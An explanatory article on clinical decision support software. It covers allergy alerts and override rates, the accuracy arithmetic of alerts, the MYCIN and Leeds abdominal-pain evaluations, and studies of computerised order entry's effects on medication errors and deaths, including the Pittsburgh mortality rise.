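# Clinical decision support from rule-based alerts to AI advice: what it has done for patients, and what that means for emergency care

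## What clinical decision support is and how it is judged

Clinical decision support is software that uses a patient's data to give a clinician advice or warnings about that patient. Examples include a warning about a drug allergy, a reminder that a vaccination is due, an estimate of the patient's risk of sepsis, and a list of possible diagnoses. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a page from the US government's health information technology office, lists its components as medical knowledge that a computer can use, information about the individual, and a system that combines the two in real time. That definition covers alerts, ready-made sets of orders for patients with a given condition, and summaries of a patient's data.

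*An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) traces the first such programs to the 1970s, when they were slow to use, connected poorly with other systems and often stayed inside universities. In the United States, they became common in hospitals after a 2009 law paid hospitals to adopt electronic records. The share of non-federal acute care hospitals with a certified electronic record rose from 59% to 97% between 2013 and 2014, according to *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The incentive rules of that period required hospitals to switch on drug-interaction and drug-allergy checks.

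Judging a clinical decision support system means asking separately whether its advice was right, whether clinicians used it and whether patients did better. Clinicians can ignore accurate advice, and they can follow advice fully without any patient doing better, so neither accuracy nor wide use is enough to show that a system benefits patients.

### A penicillin order for an allergic patient

Suppose a doctor wants to give penicillin to a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. Entering the order on a computer (computerised order entry) is the trigger. The software checks the order against patient data, in this case the allergy list, using a rule such as "if the ordered drug matches a drug on the list, warn the prescriber". A message appears and the order halts. The doctor can then change or cancel the order, or continue with it and choose a reason from a menu.

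Real systems match more widely than this. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital, where the software also warns about drugs in the same class as one on the patient's allergy list, and about drugs from other classes that might cause a similar reaction. For example, a doctor who orders the diuretic furosemide for a patient allergic to the antibiotic Bactrim gets a warning. Prescribers there received 101,492 drug-allergy alerts in 2023. Only 9.7% were for the exact drug on the patient's list, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of all the alerts.

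*Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of 60 articles, defines overriding an alert as continuing with the order unchanged, and accepting it as changing or cancelling the order so that the alert no longer applies. Overriding is often the right decision. In 70% of the Birmingham alerts, the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52% the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded, presumably without serious trouble. Across the studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, raters judged 63.4% to 100% of drug-allergy overrides appropriate, compared with 0% to 95% of drug-interaction overrides. An override rate on its own is therefore a poor guide to safety.

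The reasons physicians select from the menu are not much better. Physicians at the Birmingham hospital told Masud and colleagues that they often expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. Researchers use the term "alert fatigue" for the underlying decline in attention.

The Birmingham message is an interruptive alert, one that appears unasked and that the clinician must dismiss before continuing work. Passive advice, such as a coloured flag beside a test result, can be ignored without doing anything. Interruption seems to change behaviour. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* includes two simple before-and-after studies of it, and acceptance rose in both. A hard stop blocks the order until the clinician takes an extra step, such as calling a pharmacist, an example from *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*. A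 soft stop usually asks only for an acknowledgement. Stronger interruptions make a wrong alert more harmful, since a hard stop on a drug that the patient urgently needs delays treatment.

### Rules, learned models and language models

The system in the penicillin example is rule-based because people wrote its rule. Anyone can inspect such a rule and see why the warning appeared. The rule fails when the data it needs are missing or wrong, or when medical knowledge has changed. Sutton and colleagues describe a system that reminded doctors to vaccinate patients who had lost their spleen, which raises the risk of infection. The reminder depended on an entry in the patient's problem list, and 71% of the patients with the word "splenectomy" in their record had no such entry.

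Allergy lists, by contrast, tend to include entries that should not be there. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, cite a study of 150 patients who had a penicillin allergy on record but a negative skin test. Of the 55 who came back within a year, 20 had the allergy on their record again without good reason.

One penicillin allergy alert is also an example of an outdated rule. Cephalosporins are antibiotics that share a ring-shaped structure with penicillin, and for years software warned against giving them to penicillin-allergic patients. Later research pointed to a side chain of the molecule as the main cause of cross-reactions, and allergy specialists now consider the risk minimal. *Cephalosporin use and patient outcomes following removal of penicillin–cephalosporin cross-reactivity alerts* (Zimmer, Zagari and colleagues,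 2026) describes how three hospitals of the University of Rochester Medical Center deleted the warning in July 2023. Until then, their software continued to steer patients away from the first-choice drug.

A machine-learning model learns from past patient records to estimate a risk or assign a category. Developers supply thousands of old cases with their results instead of writing a rule such as "if allergic, warn", and a fitting procedure finds which combinations of age, earlier prescriptions and time since the first reaction went with a true allergy. Such a model can use patterns that no expert would have written down. Sutton and colleagues name two weaknesses, logic that users cannot follow (the "black box") and gaps in the available data. Because a model learns from particular patients, it may also estimate badly for another hospital's patients, or for the same hospital's a few years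 later.

A language model, such as the GPT models, reads and writes free text. It learns from a large body of general writing and can advise on any complaint that a doctor can describe. It could conclude that an allergy label is doubtful from a note about a childhood rash after amoxicillin, followed by two trouble-free courses of the same drug. A rule that only matches drug names cannot do this. But a language model can also state false things as fluently as true ones, or give a different answer when the doctor rewords the question. Its errors are plausible and scattered, so they are harder to find and correct than those of a faulty rule, which is wrong in the same way every time. This increases the danger of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong.

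### How often an alert is right

Two numbers describe a warning system's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves alone. A clinician with an alert on the screen needs a different quantity, the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition:

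positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose 2% of patients have a condition, and a system detects it with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Of 1,000 patients, 20 have the condition and the system flags 16 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 980, or 98 patients. Of the 114 alerts, 16 are correct, or about 14%.

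There are many false alerts because most patients don't have the condition. On a ward where 20% of patients had it, 160 of the same system's 240 alerts would be correct (67%), so a predictive value measured in a unit full of very sick people is a poor guide to its value in an emergency department. When a condition is rare, specificity affects predictive value more than sensitivity does. At 2% prevalence, raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the predictive value only from 14% to 17%, while raising specificity to 99% would increase it to 62%.

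Hospitals can measure these numbers by running the system on live patients without showing clinicians its output, which is called silent running. This is a sound test of accuracy, but it does not show what clinicians would do with the advice.

### From correct advice to a better outcome

Coiera (2019), in *Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory*, describes a chain from software to patient in which a user interacts with a system, receives information, changes a decision and alters the care, after which the patient's outcome may change. Each step has its own probability, and Coiera warns against assuming that a good result at one step carries over to the next.

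Advice about a patient improves the outcome only if six conditions are met. The advice must be right, and it must arrive while there is still time to act. The clinician must see it and follow it. It must change what the clinician would otherwise have done, and the treatment must help. Coiera puts the fifth condition in terms of decision theory, where information has no value if it changes no decision or outcome.

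An accurate system can still fail to improve care. *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* (Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann, 2026) illustrates this with hypothetical cases from intensive care. A model that spots misplaced breathing tubes on chest X-rays adds little, because staff already find them quickly and easily. A near-perfect prediction that a patient will need a breathing tube within 48 hours may leave the team with nothing more to do if the patient looks well and nurses already check vital signs every hour.

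The next table uses invented numbers. It starts with 1,000 patients who have the condition, and each percentage applies only to the patients left after the row above.

| Link in the chain | Share that passes | Patients remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | 80% | 800 |
| It arrives in time | 70% | 560 |
| The clinician sees it | 80% | 448 |
| The clinician follows it | 50% | 224 |
| The clinician would otherwise have acted differently | 40% | 90 |
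| The treatment helps | 10% | 9 |

Only nine of the 1,000 patients with the condition benefit, even though the treatment is good enough to spare one patient in ten a bad outcome and none of the other shares is very low. With a prevalence of 2% and a specificity of 90%, as before, those 1,000 patients come from a population of 50,000, in which the system issues 4,900 false alerts and 800 correct ones. It therefore issues more than 600 alerts for each patient who benefits.

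Raising sensitivity from 80% to 95% would help one or two more patients, whereas raising the share of advice that clinicians follow from 50% to 75% would help four or five more. The calculation also overstates the system's benefit. It leaves out patients harmed by needless treatment after a false alert, and it treats the shares as fixed, although many false alerts will lead clinicians to follow less of the advice.

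### Measuring the effect

Researchers can judge decision support by its uptake, by process measures or by patient outcomes. Uptake is the share of occasions on which clinicians use the support on offer. Process measures cover what clinicians did, such as giving a recommended drug. Patient outcomes are what happened to the patient, such as death, harm or a return visit. In drug safety, medication errors (preventable events that may lead to harm) are process measures, while adverse drug events (injuries from a drug) are patient outcomes. The AHRQ reviewers rated the evidence that order entry with decision support reduces medication errors as moderate, and the evidence that it prevents adverse drug events as low.

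*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 controlled trials and found a similar gap. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points on average. In the 30 trials that reported clinical endpoints, such as reaching a blood pressure target, the median gain was 0.3 percentage points.

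Kwan and colleagues concentrated on process because the software's immediate purpose is to change what clinicians do, and improving process can be worthwhile where it is strongly linked to health, as with vaccination. There is also a statistical reason, since the number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Other things equal, detecting an effect of 0.3 points instead of 5.8 takes more than 350 times as many patients. Many trials that report no effect on outcomes were too small to detect one.

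A study's design determines how confidently its results can be credited to the software. If individual patients were randomised, the same doctor would see alerts for some patients and not for others, might learn from the alerts, and would then treat both groups alike. A cluster-randomised trial avoids this by randomising clinicians, wards or hospitals, as 113 of the 129 trials in Kwan and colleagues' review did. Such a trial can show that the system caused a difference, but patients of the same doctor resemble one another, so 1,000 patients from ten doctors provide less information than 1,000 unrelated patients. Researchers in 18 of the 113 clustered trials made errors in accounting for this, which typically make a result look more certain than it is.

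In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the system, but sites start using it at different times, in random order. Hospitals like this design because none has to go without the system. But observations without the system come mostly from the early months and observations with it mostly from the later ones, so the effect of a new guideline or a bad flu season can be mistaken for an effect of the software unless the analysis accounts for time.

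A before-and-after study compares results before and after a system is introduced or removed, without randomisation, so it is the design most vulnerable to other changes over the same period. Among 235 patients with a serious penicillin allergy on record, Zimmer and colleagues found that cephalosporin use rose from 27% to 67% after the Rochester hospitals removed their warning. The hospitals also updated their guidelines and order sets and trained staff during that time, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from removing the warning. Treatment failed in 5.9% of patients before the change and 5.1% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No patient had an allergic reaction to a cephalosporin, but this is only partly reassuring, because zero reactions among the 78 patients who received one after the change is still compatible with a true rate of almost 4%.

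A comparison site helps separate the effect of changing an alert from trends over time. *Association Between Removal of a Warning Against Cephalosporin Use* studied 4.4 million patients who had received antibiotics at two sites, one of which removed a warning against giving cephalosporins to patients with penicillin allergy while the other kept it. Cephalosporin use among penicillin-allergic patients rose at the first site relative to the second, and relative to patients at the first site without the allergy. A general trend in prescribing would have appeared in all of these groups. Some other change at the first site, aimed at the same patients in the same months, could still explain the result, and only randomisation guards against that.

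## Early expert systems: MYCIN and the Leeds abdominal pain computer

Stanford University's MYCIN and a program in Leeds, England, for diagnosing the causes of abdominal pain were among the first decision support systems tested against practising doctors. Both did well, but neither became a routine part of hospital care. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge to one case at a time. The Leeds program based its diagnoses on counts of past patients, so it was an early machine-learning model.

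### How MYCIN reasoned

Stanford doctors and computer scientists began work on MYCIN in 1972. It recommended antibiotics for serious bloodstream infections and, later, meningitis. Treatment often has to start before the laboratory has identified the bacterium, so the program worked from incomplete information.

By 1978 MYCIN had almost 500 rules. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives one that runs roughly as follows. If the organism is Gram-negative (the result of a dye test that divides bacteria into two broad groups), is rod-shaped and grows in oxygen, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

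The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Experts set one for each rule, and a doctor could attach one to any answer. Suppose a doctor was certain of the stain (1.0), fairly sure of the rod shape (0.8) and less sure of the growth in oxygen (0.6). MYCIN took the lowest value, 0.6, as its certainty that all the conditions held, and multiplied it by the rule's 0.8 to get 0.48. If another rule supported the same family at 0.5, MYCIN added half the difference between 0.48 and 1, giving 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74.

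MYCIN chose which rules to try by backward chaining, starting from the goal and working back to the facts. The goal was to decide whether any organism needed treatment. Under one rule, an organism causing significant disease did, so the program next had to determine whether the disease was significant. Under another, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body was probably significant, so the program had to determine where the sample came from. No rule could supply that, so the program displayed a question for the doctor. A doctor who typed "WHY" instead of an answer saw the rule that had prompted the question, and typing it again showed the next rule up the chain.

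Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces a sample consultation about a 55-year-old man with bacteria in his blood. MYCIN lists four likely organisms and recommends a single drug that covers them all, gentamicin, with a dose calculated from his weight.

MYCIN's developers conceded in *Major Lessons from This Work* that their attempt to justify certainty factors by probability theory was flawed. The factors combined an organism's likelihood with the danger of leaving it untreated, and the program did not stop two rules from counting the same clue twice. But the advice did not depend on precise values, and the experts needed only four or five grades of certainty. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe later favoured belief networks, which link evidence to conclusions in a similar way but calculate with ordinary probabilities.

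### MYCIN against the specialists

An early evaluation of MYCIN on blood infections was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues hid the source of each prescription in the next evaluation, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. A physician who did not know the program's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. Five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed for each case from a written summary. They could consult textbooks and had no time limit. The team ran MYCIN on the same summaries and added the treatment each patient had received to the set of prescriptions.

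Eight meningitis experts from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions, which came to them in random order and a uniform format. They did not know that one prescriber was a computer program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 of 10 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 1 of 10 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 0 of 10 |
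| Five faculty specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5% to 62.5%) | 2 of 50 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 of 10 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 of 10 |

MYCIN received the most favourable ratings, 52 against 50 for the best faculty member, but on only ten cases. This supports the claim that it prescribed about as well as Stanford's specialists for hard meningitis cases, but is not enough to show that it prescribed better.

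The ratings also depended on the experts' preferences. MYCIN's advice did not get majority approval in three cases, each time because it recommended penicillin alone and at least half of the experts wanted broader initial treatment. In one of those cases, four of the eight experts had chosen penicillin alone themselves. The patients' own doctors had given two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, although one or none would have been enough in six of them.

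This tested whether the advice was right. No doctor acted on it, and the developers never ran the hospital ward trial they had planned. They stopped work on the infectious-disease rules in 1978.

### Bayes' theorem in Leeds

F. T. de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, chose abdominal pain lasting less than a week for his diagnostic computer because it is common, hard to diagnose and usually due to one of a few causes. Seven diagnostic categories covered more than 95% of his patients. The doctor filled in a form with the patient's symptoms and examination findings, and the computer returned a probability for each category. It used Bayes' theorem, which updates the probability of a disease according to how often a finding occurs in patients with and without that disease.

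A small example shows the method. In 1971, de Dombal's unit treated 85 patients with appendicitis and 149 with non-specific abdominal pain, meaning pain with no cause that needed surgery. Considering only these two groups, a new patient has a 36% chance of appendicitis before anyone asks a question. Now suppose that the pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen, and that this happens in 60% of appendicitis cases and 15% of non-specific ones (both invented figures). About 51 of the 85 appendicitis patients and 22 of the 149 others would have the symptom. The new probability is therefore

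51 ÷ (51 + 22) ≈ 70%

A second finding, present in 70% of appendicitis cases and 20% of the others, would raise the probability of appendicitis to about 89%. This multiplication assumes that the findings are independent among patients with the same disease. Symptoms that tend to occur together make the diagnosis look more certain than it is, a problem similar to MYCIN's double counting.

From January to December 1971, de Dombal's team tested the program on 304 patients without letting its output influence their care. The computer's most probable diagnosis matched the final one in 91.8% of cases. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%, even though that doctor often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The registrars, the mid-ranking surgeons whose findings went into the computer, were right in 77.0%.

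The difference mattered most for appendicitis. Surgeons performed more than 20 operations that found nothing to treat, and they observed six patients with appendicitis for over eight hours before deciding to operate. Following the computer would have led to six needless operations and no such delays. The computer's results are hypothetical, and the comparison comes from the unit that developed the system.

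Emergency departments receive a wider mix of patients. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977), in *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, enrolled 1,537 patients at the same Leeds hospital. Someone had to recognise and exclude 341, more than a fifth, to whom the program did not apply because their pain had lasted longer than a week, was incidental to another condition or had gone by the time of the visit.

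### The eight-centre study

Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tested the system in routine use at eight British centres, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. They compared 4,075 patients from before its introduction with 12,662 from afterwards. The computer now drew on data from 6,000 patients in 13 countries.

| Measure | Before | With the system |
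|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Operations that found nothing needing surgery | 313 a year | 174 a year |
| Appendix already perforated, among appendicitis patients | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

Patients benefited from fewer needless operations and fewer perforated appendixes, but the fall in deaths is much less certain. Adams and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.34, which means that a difference at least this large would appear by chance about one time in three if the system had no effect. They argued that the risk to patients had nevertheless fallen, because serious management errors, such as delaying necessary surgery for 24 hours, fell from 0.9% to 0.2% of patients. Deaths linked to such errors fell from 0.17% to 0.04%, but that is about seven deaths before and five after,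 too few to provide strong evidence.

The comparison was also largely before-and-after, so other changes in the hospitals could have contributed to the gain in accuracy. Some of the gain came from doctors who had previously recorded no diagnosis, which counted as an error. But the share of firm diagnoses that proved wrong also fell, from 44.0% to 31.3%.

### The form or the computer

A doctor had to complete a structured form before the computer could calculate anything. The form might have improved diagnosis on its own, by making inexperienced doctors ask every relevant question and commit to an answer. To examine this, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors at four of the eight centres into four groups, which used the form alone, the form with the computer, the form with feedback on their own past accuracy, or all three.

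The accuracy of the first diagnosis rose from 45.7% to 56.7% with the paper form alone, and to 64.8% with the form and the computer. The gain was 11 percentage points with the form, and the computer added another 8. A regression analysis in the same study estimated that the form and the computer contributed about equally. Where doctors also received feedback, every hospital averaged at least 68% accuracy.

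The 8 points credited to the computer are uncertain. Adams and colleagues do not describe assigning the doctors at random, and on-site assistants ran the program for many of the patients, so doctors in the computer groups may have had more help and attention. The study also did not separate the computer's effect on deaths from that of the rest of the package. Adams and colleagues rejected the idea that the computer explained all the improvement, and credited the whole package with motivating junior doctors to work carefully.

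On this evidence, the computer probably helped, but a trial comparing it with ordinary practice would have made its benefit look more than twice as large as it was. A fair trial of a system that depends on structured questions would compare it with asking the same questions without the system.

### Why neither system spread

Both systems took up doctors' time. A MYCIN consultation required doctors to type 50 or 60 answers, and the number grew as the developers added rules. They could not enter the key fact at the start and had to wait for the relevant question. In the eight-centre study, doctors ran the Leeds program themselves in 44.5% of the cases where they were encouraged to use it, and an assistant ran it in another 29.6%. Of the 76 users who answered a survey afterwards, 30% said it took too long when they were busy, though 94% wanted it more widely available. An assistant cost a hospital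 about £3,000 a year, more than the £2,500 price of the computer.

Much of this typing repeated earlier work, because MYCIN's users had to enter laboratory results that other computers in the same building already held. The developers did not think connecting the machines was worth the expense for a research program. MYCIN also needed a type of computer that wards and doctors' offices did not have. For all this effort, users got help with only a few conditions, whereas modern diagnosis generators propose causes for almost any complaint.

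The Leeds program was also less accurate outside de Dombal's unit. Its leading diagnosis was right in 68.2% of cases in the eight-centre study, compared with 91.8% in his unit. Adams and colleagues pointed out that the original study had relied on registrars, while theirs relied on more junior doctors, and a less reliable examination gives the computer worse data.

The result also depends on the mix of patients. Non-specific pain accounted for 49% of patients in de Dombal's unit, but 63% of those who arrived at three of the emergency departments before they had the computer. In the example above, if only one patient in ten had appendicitis, the same symptom would raise the probability to 31%, not 70%. A hospital that used another hospital's starting figures would therefore get the wrong probability, even if it did the calculation correctly.

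Doctors were also legally responsible for the treatment. MYCIN's developers had expected doctors to use a program that gave excellent advice on a recognised problem, but later called this view naive. They concluded that a doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding the alternatives may be negligent, however good the advice. They had built in the "WHY" command for this reason, but the rules it displayed were often hard to follow on their own. De Dombal's team compared their program to a stethoscope, whose evidence a doctor is free to disregard, and in the eight-centre study the few doctors who disliked the system ignored it.

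## Computerised prescribing and medication errors in Boston and Pittsburgh

Doctors had to type in facts solely to use MYCIN or the Leeds program. Computerised order entry largely removes that extra work, because doctors have to write the prescription anyway and the software can check it before it reaches the pharmacy. Hospitals adopted it mainly to reduce medication errors. There is fairly good evidence that it does, but much weaker evidence that it reduces harm to patients, and deaths rose at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh after the system was introduced.

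### What order entry can and cannot prevent

Some of the benefit doesn't depend on the software having any medical knowledge. A typed order is legible, so the pharmacist does not have to guess between two drugs with similar names. The software can also prevent trailing zeros, which turn "1.0 mg" into "10 mg" if the reader misses the decimal point. Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) list these among the advantages over paper in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, although most of their article is about errors that order entry creates.

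The order form itself prevents other errors. It can require a dose, a route and a frequency, and it can fill in a usual dose that the doctor changes only for a reason. Hospitals can also remove dangerous options from the form, so they don't need an alert that a doctor could override. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, describe hospitals where doctors can order the chemotherapy drug vincristine only as an injection or infusion into a vein, because injecting it into the spinal fluid is usually fatal.

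Finally, the software can check the order against patient data, as in the penicillin example. It can warn about an excessive single dose using little more than the drug's name and a limit. Recognising that an ordinary dose is too high for someone with failing kidneys requires a recent laboratory result and a rule linking that result to the drug, and hospitals have found such checks much harder to get working.

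Order entry does little to prevent mistakes made after the order. Two hospital studies cited by David Bates of Harvard Medical School found that about half of medication errors occur at ordering. At the children's hospital studied in *Prevention of pediatric medication errors by hospital pharmacists*, half of the potentially harmful errors happened when staff gave the drug. The software also cannot detect that a correctly written order is for the wrong diagnosis, and if the doctor has opened the wrong patient's record, it checks the order against that record.

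### Fewer errors in Boston

Bates, Leape, Cullen and colleagues (1998), in *Effect of Computerized Physician Order Entry and a Team Intervention*, studied the introduction of order entry at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They looked for drug injuries and near misses on six medical and surgical units for six months before the change, and on the same units for nine months with the system in place. Their main measure was serious medication errors that nobody caught before they reached the patient. An error was serious if it injured the patient or could have done so. Bates and colleagues reported these rates:

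| Events per 1,000 patient-days | Before | With order entry | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All serious errors that reached patients | 10.7 | 4.86 | −55% | 0.01 |
| Those that could have caused injury but did not | 5.99 | 0.98 | −84% | 0.002 |
| Those that injured the patient (preventable adverse drug events) | 4.69 | 3.88 | −17% | 0.37 |

Serious errors fell by more than half, but about 86% of that fall came from errors that injured nobody. Injuries fell by 0.81 per 1,000 patient-days, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Order entry may mostly prevent errors that seldom cause injury, or the study may have been too small to show its effect on injuries.

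The 55% comes from a before-and-after comparison, because every unit had order entry by the second period. The study's randomised comparison tested a team intervention that changed the role of pharmacists. Half the units received it in the second period, in addition to order entry, and it added no benefit.

The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that large employers founded to press hospitals on safety, has since applied that figure to harm as well as errors. Its *Factsheet: Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2026) correctly describes it as a fall in errors, but its press release *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026) credits order entry with reducing harm from prescribing errors by as much as 55%. In Boston, the reduction in harm was 17% and was not statistically significant.

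### More deaths in Pittsburgh

Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced a commercial order entry system hospital-wide over six days in October 2002. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, studied children transferred there from other hospitals for specialised care, and expected to find that deaths had fallen. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 such children died (2.80%), compared with 36 of 548 (6.57%) in the five months after it. At the earlier rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died.

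Han and colleagues adjusted for other factors linked to death and estimated that the odds of dying were 3.28 times as high with the new system. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was 1.94 to 5.55.

The explanations centre on delay. Doctors had been able to write orders before a child arrived, but with the new system they had to wait until the child was in the hospital. Christopher Longhurst, who oversaw the introduction of the same company's software at Stanford's children's hospital, described this change in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) (CPOE stands for computerised physician order entry). Joseph Carcillo, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, described other causes of delay in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006), a trade newsletter article. A handwritten order took seconds, but an order for a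 child entering intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks. While a pharmacist was working on an order, the doctor could not add another. Nurses used to take urgent drugs from a dispensing machine near the bedside, but now had to wait for the order to pass through the system.

Medication safety measures would not have revealed the problem. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that an earlier study at the same hospital had found a significant improvement in adverse drug events after the change. Both findings can be true because a child's death caused by a ten-minute delay in giving a drug does not count as an adverse drug event.

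The study still has the weaknesses of a before-and-after design. The 13 months before the change covered every season, while the five months after it covered only autumn and winter, when the mix of illnesses may differ. The number of deaths was also small. In a letter to the journal, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) pointed to the changes in procedure that came with the software. Moving drugs to the central pharmacy, for instance, was a decision about how to run the hospital, and other hospitals can buy the same program without making that decision.

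### No rise in Seattle or New York, and a fall at Stanford

Seattle Children's Hospital installed the same system in 2003. Its leaders first worked with their counterparts in Pittsburgh to find out what had gone wrong. They prepared standard sets of orders to make entry faster, kept a way to get drugs outside the system in emergencies, and stressed that doctors and nurses should still talk face to face. Del Beccaro, Jeffries, Eisenberg and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized provider order entry implementation*, found no change in deaths in the hospital's children's intensive care unit over the following 13 months.

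Montefiore Medical Center in New York also saw no rise in deaths after introducing order entry in its intensive care units for newborns and children. *Mortality before and after initiation of a computerized physician order entry system* gives adjusted odds of death 0.71 times as high as before, with a confidence interval from 0.32 to 1.57. That range includes a large fall and a rise of about half, but not a tripling. However, these children were admitted directly, so a ban on ordering before arrival could do them less harm.

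The most favourable result came from Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford, which introduced computerised prescribing in November 2007. *Decrease in Hospital-Wide Mortality Rate* (Longhurst et al., 2010) compared 80,063 discharges before the change with 17,432 after it. The adjusted monthly death rate fell by 20%, equivalent to 36 fewer deaths in 18 months. The confidence interval ran from 0.8% to 40%, so it only just excludes no change.

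The hospital was making other improvements at the same time, including rapid response teams for deteriorating patients and new staffing in intensive care. Longhurst called the result a correlation, as Friedman (2010) reported for Stanford's medical school. He also told Healthcare Innovation that harm from medication had not changed significantly and had already been rare when doctors used paper order sets. If the software saved lives, it probably did so in some way other than reducing this harm. It may have helped by speeding up treatment, since patients received urgent drugs about 20% sooner after the order.

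Delay is therefore the leading explanation for the deaths in Pittsburgh, and faster care is a leading explanation for the improvement at Stanford. Pittsburgh, Stanford and Seattle all used software from the same company, Cerner, but their preparation differed. Stanford began its project almost two years before going live, customised the program heavily, and regularly reported 32 measures to its board, including deaths and the time taken to carry out urgent orders. Pittsburgh was also among the first children's hospitals to try computerised prescribing, and the others learned from it.

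None of these studies was randomised, and they covered different groups of children, so chance or differences between the patients may explain some of the contrast. Preparation is still the most plausible explanation, and the precautions taken in Seattle are inexpensive. They are particularly relevant to emergency departments, where many patients, like the children transferred to Pittsburgh, need several drugs soon after arrival. A system that reduces errors can still harm these patients if it adds minutes to each order.

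### Errors that the software created

Koppel and colleagues studied how computerised order entry could contribute to medication errors, whereas Bates and colleagues had measured how much it reduced them. Between 2002 and 2004, Koppel's team interviewed and shadowed staff at a 750-bed teaching hospital and surveyed 261 junior doctors, 88% of the target group. They identified 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely.

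Many errors came from reasonable misreadings of the screen. The system listed the tablet sizes the pharmacy stocked, and doctors mistook them for recommended doses. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy stocked 10 mg units, a doctor unfamiliar with the drug might order 10 mg. In the survey, 73% of the junior doctors said they had used the display to find a low dose for an unfamiliar drug in the previous three months.

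Others arose where the software did not fit the way the hospital worked:

- Changing a dose and cancelling the old order were separate steps, so a patient could receive both doses. Because the display was fragmented, 51% of the doctors had been several hours late in cancelling a drug.
- Reminders to renew antibiotics were stickers on the paper chart, which doctors no longer opened when ordering. In the survey, 83% had seen an unintended gap in a patient's antibiotic treatment.
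- An intern who entered an evening order after midnight and asked for the drug "tomorrow" delayed it by a whole day.
- Seeing all of one patient's drugs could take 20 screens, and some screens did not show the patient's name. More than half of the doctors (55%) had had trouble telling whose orders they were writing.

The allergy warnings in this system appeared only after the doctor had placed the order. Some doctors ignored them and relied on the pharmacist to catch the problem instead.

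Critics objected that Koppel and colleagues had studied a single hospital and a system first developed in the late 1960s (American Medical News, 2005). The researchers acknowledged that their findings might not apply everywhere, but noted that the product had held up to 60% of the market. A more serious limitation is that they did not count errors or injuries, or compare the system with paper. Their finding that order entry creates new kinds of error is compatible with the Boston finding that it reduces the total number of errors.

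Later incident reports suggest that the problem extended beyond one old product. Researchers reviewed 2,522 reports of ordering errors from six sites, and 51.9% involved the order entry system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Med ordering errors linked to CPOE use*. The most common problems listed in *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* were orders that did not reach the right place, wrong doses and duplicate orders. Staff choose which incidents to report, so these figures don't measure how often such errors occur. The reports were often too vague to reveal a cause, and the researchers could assign one in only 31% of the order entry cases.

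### How many dangerous orders get through

Since 2008, the Leapfrog Group has offered a test that hospitals can use to check whether their prescribing systems warn of dangerous drug orders. A hospital enters 10 to 14 fictitious patients into its live record system, with ages, diagnoses and laboratory results. A clinician then orders drugs for them and notes any warnings. Most of the dangerous orders come from real cases in which a patient was injured or died. The score is the share of dangerous orders that the system flags. The test also includes harmless orders, and hospitals that report too many warnings on them are disqualified.

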